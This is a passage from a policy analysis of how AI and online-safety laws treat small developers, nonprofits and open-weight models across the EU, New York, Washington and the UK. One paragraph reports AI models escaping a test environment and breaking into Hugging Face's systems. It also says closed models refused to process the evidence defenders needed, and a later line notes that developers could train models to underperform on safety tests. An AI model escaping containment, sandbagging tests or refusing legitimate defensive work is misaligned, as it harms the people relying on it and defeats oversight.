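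None of this was in the European Commission's proposal of September 2016, which applied to any service that stored large amounts of users' uploads and gave the public access to them. Programmers objected early because they build software largely out of other people's published code, and a filter that mistook permitted copying for infringement could remove a component that thousands of other programs depend on. Free Software Foundation Europe and OpenForum Europe, two groups that promote open software, campaigned on this point as Save Code Share, and GitHub lobbied as well. By summer 2018 both the member states and the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had added exclusions to their drafts. That July the Italian Wikipedia hid its pages in protest, and Parliament voted 318 to 278 to reopen the committee's text.

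The version that Parliament adopted in September 2018 exempted all micro and small enterprises too. In the final negotiations, France opposed that exemption and Germany defended it. The compromise was Article 17(6), which sets limits on age, turnover and audience.

Volunteers at the German Wikipedia shut the site down for a day in March 2019, shortly before the final vote, although the Directive would not apply to it. They were worried about filters on the rest of the web, where they find and share material. A named exemption protects the project it names, but the sites that project depends on may still have to comply.

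There is little hard evidence on the effect of the clauses. Wikipedia and GitHub have not had to buy licences or filter uploads under Article 17, which is what the campaigners wanted. The Directive required the Commission to assess the concession for young services by June 2024, but many governments were late in passing the national laws to implement it, and in July 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them. Small services in those countries therefore had little experience of the rule by the time of the assessment. German legislators evidently thought the concession too narrow. Their law presumes that a service of any age with a turnover of up to €1 million does not have to block uploads, unless a rights owner shows otherwise.

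### Nonprofits in American federal law

In the United States, nonprofits often escape federal duties without anyone having argued for an exemption. When Congress puts a new duty on online services, it often has the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it by treating a breach as an unfair or deceptive business practice, which the FTC already has the power to act against. But the FTC's own statute covers only corporations that carry on business for their own profit or that of their members, so genuine charities are exempt from it and from most later laws that rely on it. The federal law on children's online privacy also excludes such nonprofits from its definition of an operator.

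Nonprofit status does not always put an organization outside the FTC's authority. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could act against a nonprofit association because it gave its members, who were for-profit dentists, substantial economic benefits such as insurance and marketing help. That reasoning does not cover a charity that serves the public. If Congress put testing duties on AI developers and left the FTC to enforce them with its ordinary powers, Ai2 and EleutherAI would be exempt whatever they trained, but a company owned by a charity would not be. State attorneys general enforce the state AI laws, so those laws do not have this gap.

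Congress deliberately gave the FTC authority over nonprofits in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The FTC's authority covers the Act's removal rule, which since 19 May 2026 has required websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act has no size threshold, so a volunteer forum has the same 48 hours as Instagram.

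A person harmed by a picture online suffers the same harm whether a charity or a company hosts it. Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, by contrast, mostly governs payments between platforms and rights owners, so a free encyclopedia could be exempted with little harm to anyone. AI safety laws contain both kinds of duty. A duty to write documentation for business customers is closer to a licensing rule, while a duty to prevent a model from helping someone make a weapon is closer to a duty to take down the picture.

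### The exemptions in the EU AI Act

The drafters of the EU AI Act wrote separate exemptions for research, for open-source systems and for open-source models.

Article 2 of the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with research and testing before a release. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also omits models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A university can therefore train any model on its own machines without duties under the Act. But the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft from April 2025, lists uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. Scientists publish so that others can check and extend their work, so the research exemption tends to end when the model becomes useful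 to other scientists.

A developer might reply that it is not on a market, since the Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, occasional supply by charities or hobbyists is normally not commercial, but nonprofits can act commercially. A doctoral student who posts one modified model could fairly make this argument, but it is weaker for the Apertus team, whose backers include a telecoms company and whose users include a canton.

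Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under its transparency rules, which cover chatbots and artificially generated media. A volunteer's open-source tool for sorting photographs is exempt, but one that ranks job applicants is not. In the Act's terms, a system is a model together with what people need to use it, such as an interface. The exemption does not cover the model inside the system, which comes under the separate rules for general-purpose models.

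For those models, Article 53(2) and Article 54(6) lift three duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines sets out the position:

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| A representative in the EU, for developers outside it | Lifted | Applies |
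| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Does not arise | Applies |

The relief is substantial despite the small number of rows. Exempt providers do not have to document the model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use, or keep that documentation up to date for as long as the model is in circulation. The third row matters to Apertus in particular, because Switzerland is outside the EU and its universities would otherwise have to appoint a representative there.

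The two duties that remain concern the training data. Publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data, so an open licence does not replace a summary of it or a policy on copyright owners who have opted out of training. A developer that already publishes its whole dataset can write the summary with little effort, while one that releases weights without disclosing its data has more to do.

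Some models that the public calls open do not qualify, because the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The AI Office's draft let developers require only credit for their work and the same or comparable terms for later versions. The Commission's final guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, restrict users above a certain size, or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. The licence for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, would probably fail because it requires large companies that resell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. A research-only licence helps a university claim that its model exists solely for science, but if that claim fails, the university cannot get the open-source relief either.

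The developer must also not make money from the model. Under the AI Office's draft, a developer would lose the exemption by charging for access or technical support, or by using personal data collected through the model for anything other than improving security or compatibility. Payments between microenterprises, which in EU law have fewer than ten staff, would not count as monetisation, and neither would posting the model on an open repository. The final text keeps the ban on monetisation. Developers can still accept grants under it, but an organisation that sold support contracts to rely less on grants could lose the exemption.

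The draft would also have covered many more small developers, because it proposed counting a model as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP of training compute. The Commission raised this to 10^23 in the final guidelines, which spared EleutherAI's Comma model, whose training took more than eight times the draft figure. Raising the threshold did more for EleutherAI than the named exemption could have done, because it also removed the requirements for a copyright policy and a data summary.

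All open-source relief ends once a model has systemic risk. Publishing a model can replace documentation, since anyone can examine the files, but it can't replace evaluating the model or guarding against its misuse. The Act's preamble adds that corrective measures are harder to apply after an open release, so it treats early notice of such models as especially important. A university's duties therefore increase sharply at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and if it disputes the classification, they apply until the Commission agrees. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* (2026) notes that the Commission has said the threshold is under review.

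Developers who share a project have to work out who its provider is. Under the AI Office's draft, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator, but sometimes the consortium itself. For Apertus, three institutions and their lawyers have to answer that question, while a project run by volunteers on a chat server may have no obvious coordinator.

### Universities under the RAISE Act

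New York's legislators exempted a kind of institution rather than a kind of release. The RAISE Act as they passed it in 2025 provided that accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent that" they were engaging in academic research. It also moved a developer's duties to the new owner if the developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model. The amended Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutes that shares a publicly and privately funded supercomputing centre in Buffalo.

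Naming Empire AI makes sense, because a shared machine is the most likely way for academics to reach 10^26 FLOP. For now the clause is mostly a precaution, since even Apertus, among the largest academic models, is far below that threshold. The clause oddly excludes the nonprofits Ai2 and EleutherAI, which do research similar to that of many university departments but are not colleges or universities. It also wouldn't cover an out-of-state university that released a frontier model in New York, so that university would have the basic duties on transparency and incidents.

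### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The debate in Washington has been about how a model is released, regardless of who releases it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set a precedent in January 2025, when it restricted the export of the most advanced models' weights. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the rule exempted publicly available weights. An export control can do little about a file that people abroad can already download. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, according to the Harvard Law Review.

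The question had become urgent by July 2026. Kimi K3 had been released, White House officials had accused its maker of distilling an Anthropic model, and nearly 200 start-ups had asked the President in a letter not to ban Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and the Linux Foundation, published their own letter. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised it. OpenAI and Google signed within a day, and Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

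Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement, argues that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also argues that open weights help safety. A few closed models are, in its words, "single points of failure" that can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, whereas many people can examine an open one. It adds that defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give researchers more access to computing. They do not ask for an exemption by name, but a law that followed their advice would treat open release as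 something to protect.

An incident that same week gave some support to the point about defenders. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. According to ComplexDiscovery, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. This one case shows that defenders can need open models, but it is weaker evidence that defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

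The signatories also have their own interests. ComplexDiscovery points out that Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and that Meta and the French company Mistral publish such models. EleutherAI and Mozilla signed, but nonprofits are a small minority on the August list, which includes neither Ai2 nor any university. The open developers with the least money could benefit from the letter but had a small part in it.

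Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disputed that openness reliably favours defenders and proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His proposal would exempt a small university model because it is weak, but would not exempt a powerful model for being open.

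A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which developers may give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the programme's framework around 1 August and showed it to technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) also reported that the framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Drawing on American reports, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking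 abilities, and that an open-weight model might still face review later if its abilities rose sharply.

The government has not published the framework's text. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source companies were largely absent from the meetings where officials previewed it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed the question of which models the framework covers as unresolved in *The Many Open Questions*. In early November, the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Several news organisations report that the framework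 omits open-weight models, but they rely largely on unnamed people, and no public official document confirms it. Developers cannot check whether a model with a restrictive licence counts as open, or how large a jump in ability would trigger a review.

Some critics of the omission worry about China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the policy could help Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied that a voluntary programme was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models, and that the government is dealing with them separately. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put their makers on its export blacklist.

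The other criticism is about safety. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should include open-weight models because they can misbehave just as closed ones do. Testing before release also matters more for open models, since nobody can withdraw them afterward. The reported option of reviewing an open model later would be too late for the version already released, though it might help with the next.

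### Does a named exemption reward the wrong thing?

Exempting universities or charities by name favors a legal form, which is a poor guide to conduct. A model's weights are no safer because a university trained them. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it trained GPT-2 and announced in February 2019 that it would hold back the full model for fear of misuse. A blanket exemption for nonprofits would have covered OpenAI, but an exemption for charities would not cover a two-person company that publishes its weights, data and code.

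Supporters can reply that the better exemptions depend on what an organisation does. Article 2(6) of the Copyright Directive depends on whether a service organises uploads for profit, and its software clause protects GitHub, a business, because of what people do there. Under Article 53(2) of the AI Act, a company gets the same relief as a university if its licence is free and it does not charge. New York's clause covers universities only for their academic research. Where an exemption does depend on legal form, it is easier to apply. A charity's status is on a public register, and a developer knows before it starts training whether it has that status, while a regulator would have to investigate a claim to be acting in the public interest. A test based on conduct needs more policing, because companies have a motive to call a model open when its licence keeps rivals out.

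The reply works well for duties to document, license and disclose, where the exempt conduct already achieves much of the law's purpose, but less well for duties to test for dangerous abilities. The EU ends its open-source relief at the systemic-risk tier for that reason, whereas the American framework, if the reports are right, exempts open models even at the highest levels of ability. The American exemption does depend on conduct, but that conduct is releasing weights, which nobody can recall.

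## The case for covering everyone in proportion to risk

Size thresholds and named exemptions both leave some developers or services with no duties. The ministers behind the UK's Online Safety Act thought this was a mistake, because a forum that encourages suicide can lead to someone's death however few members it has and whether or not its owner makes money. The Act therefore covers services of any size that carry users' posts, apart from a few exempt kinds, and the duties increase with the danger and, to a lesser extent, with the size of the audience. Even the smallest services covered must assess their own risks, because nobody can tell which services are dangerous without checking.

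### What a small forum must do

The Act applies to services anywhere in the world that have links with the UK. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) cites the government's estimate that it covers 25,000 providers in the UK, 80% of them micro-businesses with fewer than ten employees. Exempting micro-businesses would therefore have excluded about 20,000 of these providers.

Suppose a volunteer runs a gardening forum with 2,000 members, public threads and private messages. The volunteer first has to find out whether the Act applies, and can use Ofcom's online questionnaire, *Regulation checker*, to do so. A blog whose readers can only comment on the author's own posts is exempt, but the Act covers the forum as a user-to-user service because members can start threads and write to one another.

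The volunteer must then assess the risk of illegal content. A new service has three months from its launch to do this, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*. The volunteer must consider how likely each of 17 kinds of priority offence is on the forum, including terrorism, fraud, human trafficking and encouraging suicide, as well as any other illegal content. Most will be unlikely among gardeners, but an adult could use private messages to approach a child, and a thread of plants for sale could attract fraud. The volunteer must assess the risks again before any significant change, such as adding live video, and Ofcom recommends reviewing the assessment at least once a year.

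The volunteer also needs a children's access assessment. A provider can conclude that children cannot access its service only if it uses highly effective age checks, which hobby forums rarely have. Without them, the volunteer must consider whether a significant number of children use the forum or are likely to. If so, the volunteer must assess the risks to those children. If not, Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* requires another access assessment within a year.

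Finally, the volunteer must record in writing how they carried out the assessment, its findings, the safety measures in use, and any measures used in place of those Ofcom recommends.

### How Ofcom scales the measures

Ofcom's codes of practice recommend safety measures according to a service's size and the result of its own risk assessment. The codes on illegal content contain 41 measures for user-to-user services. Ofcom's *Statement at a glance* defines a large service as one with more than seven million monthly UK users, about a tenth of the population. It also groups services by whether they have a low risk of every kind of illegal harm, a medium or high risk of one kind, or a medium or high risk of several.

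| Type of service | Measures that always apply | Measures that apply to some |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, low risk | 14 | 0 |
| Smaller, one kind of risk | 16 | 6 |
| Smaller, several kinds of risk | 26 | 7 |
| Large, low risk | 27 | 2 |
| Large, several kinds of risk | 28 | 11 |

These counts leave out the stronger measures in Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

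A small service with several kinds of risk has almost as many fixed measures as a large service with low risk. The gardening forum has 14, and a well-run forum would already do many of them. The volunteer must name someone responsible for compliance, review suspect posts and quickly remove illegal ones, handle complaints and appeals, publish clear terms and remove the accounts of banned terrorist organisations. One of the 14 is a concession that lets the volunteer disregard manifestly unfounded complaints. The forum does not need moderation targets, staff training or a written code of conduct, which Ofcom recommends for every large service and for small ones with several risks.

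For some measures, a service's risk matters more than its size. Hash matching compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Among smaller services at high risk of such images, Ofcom recommends it for those with more than 700,000 monthly UK users and for file-sharing sites of any size. A file-sharing site with 500 users may therefore need it, while a low-risk discussion site with six million does not. Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, gave MPs another example in December 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). Under Ofcom's children's codes, services of any size with a high risk of content such as bullying should let users block and mute each other, while those with a medium risk need to do so only if they have more than 700,000 users.

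### Why the government refused a size floor

In 2025 more than 550,000 people signed a petition for the Act's repeal. The petition's creator, Alex Baynham, was worried about hobby forums, some of which had closed rather than comply. The government's reply, on UK Parliament's *Repeal the Online Safety Act* page, gave two main reasons for including small services. An exemption would put small forums dedicated to encouraging suicide or self-harm beyond Ofcom's enforcement powers, and forums that seem harmless can bring adults into contact with children. Ofcom's chief executive had similarly called the smallest services a potentially significant risk, especially those that host the most harmful content, in *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to the Secretary of State* (Dawes, 2024).

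Lewis Atkinson, the MP who opened Parliament's debate on the petition, agreed that an exemption based on size alone would be wrong. But according to Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2025), he thought legislators might consider size and risk together. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, had suggested exempting small, low-risk sites. Someone would still have to decide which sites were low-risk. If a site's owner decided, Ofcom would want to see the reasoning, which is more or less what a risk assessment is. If Ofcom decided, it could receive thousands of applications. In practice, this exemption would therefore differ from the present law mostly in how long the assessment had to be.

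The government's reasons justify letting Ofcom act against any service, but they are a weaker case for requiring every service to write a risk assessment, because a person who sets up a forum to encourage suicide is unlikely to assess its risks honestly. Parliament could have kept Ofcom's power over every harmful service while requiring written assessments only from larger or riskier ones.

However, the paperwork makes enforcement easier. Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK's Online Safety Act #1*, a law firm's review of 2025, describes how Ofcom began with services it suspected of doing little or nothing to comply. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan partly for not completing a risk assessment. A regulator can prove that an assessment is missing much more easily than it can prove that a site's design led to a particular crime. The drawback is that low-risk services must all produce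 assessments too.

### Amodei's argument about open weights

Dario Amodei made a similar case about AI in a July 2026 post, published by Anthropic, that replied to the industry letter in defence of open weights. He argues that how a company distributes a model should not decide whether the government restricts it. His main concern is that an authoritarian state will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. Openness makes no difference to this danger, and he suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army.

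Amodei's other concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models will be seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Here he does think open weights may carry more risk, because developers lose control of them. In his example, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. But he wants governments to test for this extra risk rather than presume it, so his proposed tests would apply whether or not a model is open.

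A rule that treats open and closed models alike could still affect them differently. Suppose two models can both give useful help with a pathogen. A company that keeps its weights private can show testers that its filters block such requests. An open developer must assume that some users will remove the filters, so its model would probably fail a test that the closed one passes. Openness would then affect the result only for models that have dangerous abilities. Amodei mentions research on modular training as one possible way to make open weights safer.

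According to Axios, critics including White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if tests kept capable open models that compete with its own off the market. It would gain nothing from tests of weak models, and Amodei spoke approvingly of industry proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia. Ofcom requires at least an assessment from every service it regulates, but under these proposals a developer below the capability threshold would have no duties.

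### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing

Anthropic (2026) had published a more detailed plan in June, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. Amodei explained the thinking behind it in an essay released at the same time, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models with aircraft, which can kill many people if they are badly designed. He wants independent testers to examine the models and the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as an aviation regulator can ground a plane.

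The plan focuses on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would test their models for all four, publish a safety framework and issue a risk report every six months. They would report serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months after the law is enacted, they would also have to start bringing in an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models and to unredacted risk reports.

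This plan is narrower than the July post suggests because it has a size threshold. It applies to developers whose models require more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would avoid two problems with the American state laws, since it would not count a retailer's grocery sales and would cover a start-up with huge spending but no revenue. But a university or small nonprofit would have no duties under the plan, even if its model could help someone make a weapon. Amodei's call in July to test all sufficiently capable models would cover that university.

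Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. If the plan also dropped its revenue and spending test, it would be close to the view that everyone should be covered. Legislators would then have to decide how a small developer must show that its model is safe.

### What the EU does about smaller models

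The EU AI Act already lets regulators cover a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, even if its training took far less than 10^25 FLOP. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users.

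A university model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore move into the upper tier, and take on its duties, without further training. The university could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new and detailed reasons. Some of the criteria fit open models poorly. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users, but people can download an open model without registering with anyone.

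The Act also requires regulators to take account of a developer's size. Its preamble calls for simplified ways for small firms to comply without excessive cost. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, puts some of this into effect. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Act, the reporting commitments in such a code must reflect differences in size and capacity. The Code's safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones. These firms can also ask the AI Office for help with the independent evaluation of their models.

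These terms may not help a university. Under EU law, a small or medium-sized enterprise must have fewer than 250 staff, and a firm in the next category up must have fewer than 750. ETH Zurich and EPFL each employ thousands of people, although the team behind Apertus is much smaller. EU law also generally doesn't count a body as a small or medium-sized enterprise if public authorities control a quarter or more of it. EleutherAI, with 15 staff, is much closer to the firms the drafters had in mind. A law that scales duties by size would work better if it counted the project's people and money rather than the whole institution's.

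### A worked case for a university laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory with six staff plans to release an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is less than an eighth of the EU's upper threshold. A proportionate law could require a short set of tasks from every developer, and more only if the first tests found something dangerous. The table shows one possible version, which borrows from Ofcom's approach, California's transparency report and Anthropic's plan.

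| Task | Every developer | Extra work if a test finds a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Document | One form giving the compute, data sources, licence, intended uses, test results and a contact address | A written account of the danger, the safeguards and who approved the release |
| Test | Published question sets on biology and hacking, with the scores compared to those of open models already available | Expert tests by a public body, including on a copy fine-tuned to remove its safeguards |
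| Report | The form, sent to the regulator on the day of release, and any serious incident the laboratory learns of, within 15 days | The expert results, sent 30 days before release so that the regulator can object |

The laboratory could copy most of the form from the technical paper it would publish anyway. The first round of tests would also need little computing. Answering 2,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or roughly one nine-millionth of the training compute. Fine-tuning a copy on 100 million tokens would take 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, about one sixty-thousandth of the training compute. The expensive part of the second column would be expert time, which is why the public body would do that work and pay for it.

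Comparing new models with existing open ones keeps the burden low for most academic work. If people can already download a model that answers the biology questions better, releasing one that scores lower adds little danger. But the comparison would be misleading if releasing the earlier model had been a mistake, so the regulator would have to choose the reference models.

If the laboratory learned of a serious fault, the law would require it to put a warning on the download page and correct the fault in the next version. It would not have to monitor its users or recall the model, since it could do neither. A doctoral student who posted a fine-tuned copy would fill in only the parts of the form that had changed and run the questions again.

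### Can a small developer know where it stands?

Critics object that a volunteer cannot know in advance what "proportionate" means. Smith treats foreseeability as a basic principle of law, meaning that people should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what they must do to comply. A regulator decides whether an assessment was good enough only after reading it, which may be after something has gone wrong. The maximum fine under the Online Safety Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Atkinson told MPs that some forum owners were not reassured to hear that prosecution was "unlikely".

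Ofcom's materials partly support the critics. Gilbert (2025), in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?*, worked through the process as a forum owner would and found 84 pages of guidance on assessing risk and a 33-page template for records. He sympathised with volunteers who found this too much. Ofcom warns in its *Illegal content duties record keeping template* that using the template "does not guarantee your compliance". According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom also expects providers to give evidence for a "low" rating. The gardening forum's owner could therefore complete every page and still be unsure whether "low" was the right rating.

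In practice, the risk to such an owner seems small. Gilbert thinks the chance of Ofcom acting against a harmless forum is vanishingly small, and Ofcom's *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act* says the regulator is not setting out to penalise small, low-risk services that try to comply in good faith. But Ofcom can change this policy, and a university's lawyers will base their advice on the statute.

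Supporters of proportionate duties reply that legislators can settle most of these questions in advance with templates, fixed checklists and safe harbours, which are rules that treat anyone who takes certain steps as having complied. Under the Online Safety Act, for example, a provider that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as having met the corresponding safety duties. But this safe harbour doesn't cover the risk assessment that determines which measures apply, so the volunteer can be certain about the 14 measures and still not know whether others are required.

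A fixed checklist could close that gap. If a forum had, say, fewer than 10,000 members, no private messages, no live video and no image uploads, the law could treat it as low-risk until one of those facts changed. Tom Collins MP made a similar proposal in the December 2025 debate, suggesting that a small business with a simple service could gain a "presumption of compliance" by meeting an industry standard. Murray replied in general terms and pointed to the review of the Act, which the government will not complete before 2029.

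Some of the people who shaped the Act distrust detailed lists of rules. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government published its plans for the law in 2019, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that a list of dos and don'ts for platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. In the same session, the law professor Lorna Woods defended broad principles because they cope better with new technology (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Their argument is stronger for large companies that constantly change their products than for a gardening forum that has worked the same way for fifteen years.

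A more serious difficulty is that a forum's features don't reveal its purpose. A small text-only forum that encourages suicide could pass the test above. The safe harbour would need an exception for owners who know that their forum is causing serious harm, or who set it up to do so. Applying the exception would again require some judgement after the fact, but about something the owner already knows, so an honest volunteer could still tell whether they were protected.

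For AI developers, documentation is the easiest part to settle in advance. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, Khan (2026) finds that lawmakers could introduce transparency rules quickly because templates already exist in SB 53, the EU Code and the companies' own reports. She adds that a law must still specify which fields to fill in, how often and where to file the result. For an open release, a law could judge the developer by the checklist in force on the release date and protect it from later changes.

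Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to reduce to a checklist. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A regulator could publish a question set and a passing score, but developers might train their models to do badly on those questions, and the score could become outdated within months. If the regulator can revise the test at any time, developers lose some certainty. If the law guarantees that a passing score protects them, the public bears the risk that the test missed something.

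## The case for regulating uses and leaving models alone

The fourth camp would put no duties on anyone for making a model, which avoids the problem of writing safety tests for small developers. The law would instead punish people who use a model to do harm. A university that published a model's weights would have nothing to file. A bank that used those weights to refuse loans to black applicants would break the same civil rights law as a bank whose staff did it by hand.

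Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), notes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that American lawmakers put no duties on the technical protocols behind websites and email, and held the people who misused them to account. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no special rules govern how hammers are made. Perault argues that fraud, civil rights and consumer protection laws already apply when the offender uses AI, although prosecutors may need money and technical training to bring such cases. Hacking is also a crime whatever tool the hacker uses. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls rules on development a "bank shot", an indirect way to hit a target that the law could aim at directly.

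The hammer comparison leaves out product liability. If the head flies off because the factory fitted it badly, the injured person can sue the manufacturer. A maker who failed to take reasonable care can also be liable for negligence. Existing law therefore covers some careless development, but only after an injury, and it is unclear how it would treat a charity that posts a model file for free and has no contact with the person who misuses it.

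Rules on use can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to regulate the largest companies as a whole, think such rules are often more onerous than rules on models, and give the EU AI Act and a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, as examples. The burden falls first on the hospital or employer, and it can deter them from adopting AI at all. A hospital that has to document its software may also choose a supplier with a compliance department over a free model from EleutherAI.

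### Who holds the view

a16z has a direct financial interest. In a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm describes itself as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers. It often speaks for "Little Tech", by which it means start-ups and entrepreneurs. Ai2 and EleutherAI would benefit from much of what it asks for, but they are not the businesses it funds.

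Andrew Ng argued against SB 1047 on the same grounds in 2024. He is a Stanford computer scientist and also runs AI Fund, which builds and backs start-ups. David Sacks, the White House adviser who co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, said in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

Think tanks are more divided. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argues in *More on SB 53*, published in Out of Control, that the Californian law's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation takes funding from technology companies, would keep rules on both uses and models. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that laws on use should address discrimination and privacy, while a separate, narrow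 law should cover the few models that could cause mass casualties.

a16z has itself moved some way towards rules on models. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would have Congress require developers of base models to disclose:

- who built the model;
- its release date and the period its training data covers;
- its intended uses and the kinds of input and output it supports;
- its languages;
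- its terms of service or licence.

This is close to the seven items in California's short transparency report. Like California, a16z would exempt less powerful models. It would also have a federal technical office test models for abilities relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether developers should have to assess catastrophic risks themselves, submit to audits and report incidents.

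### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when companies steer the rules meant to restrain them. Applied to AI, the argument is that large developers support safety rules because they already employ the people needed to comply. Their experts then help write the standards, which come to resemble what those companies already do. Later, legislators lower the threshold at which the rules apply, and the small developers they promised to spare must meet standards designed for their largest rivals.

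Perault argues that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance. But the big developers' own proposals in 2026 would mostly exempt start-ups. A developer at the $1 billion annual spending threshold in Anthropic's June plan could hire twenty compliance staff at $300,000 each for $6 million, or 0.6% of its research budget.

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* makes a better version of the argument. It accepts that the threshold spares small laboratories and focuses on the company that grows past it. That company then needs outside evaluators and regular reports, and may face a court order that pauses its next release. The essay calls this a "permissioned frontier". Delay could hurt such a challenger far more than the salaries would. It would matter less to a university, which rarely competes to bring a product to market first.

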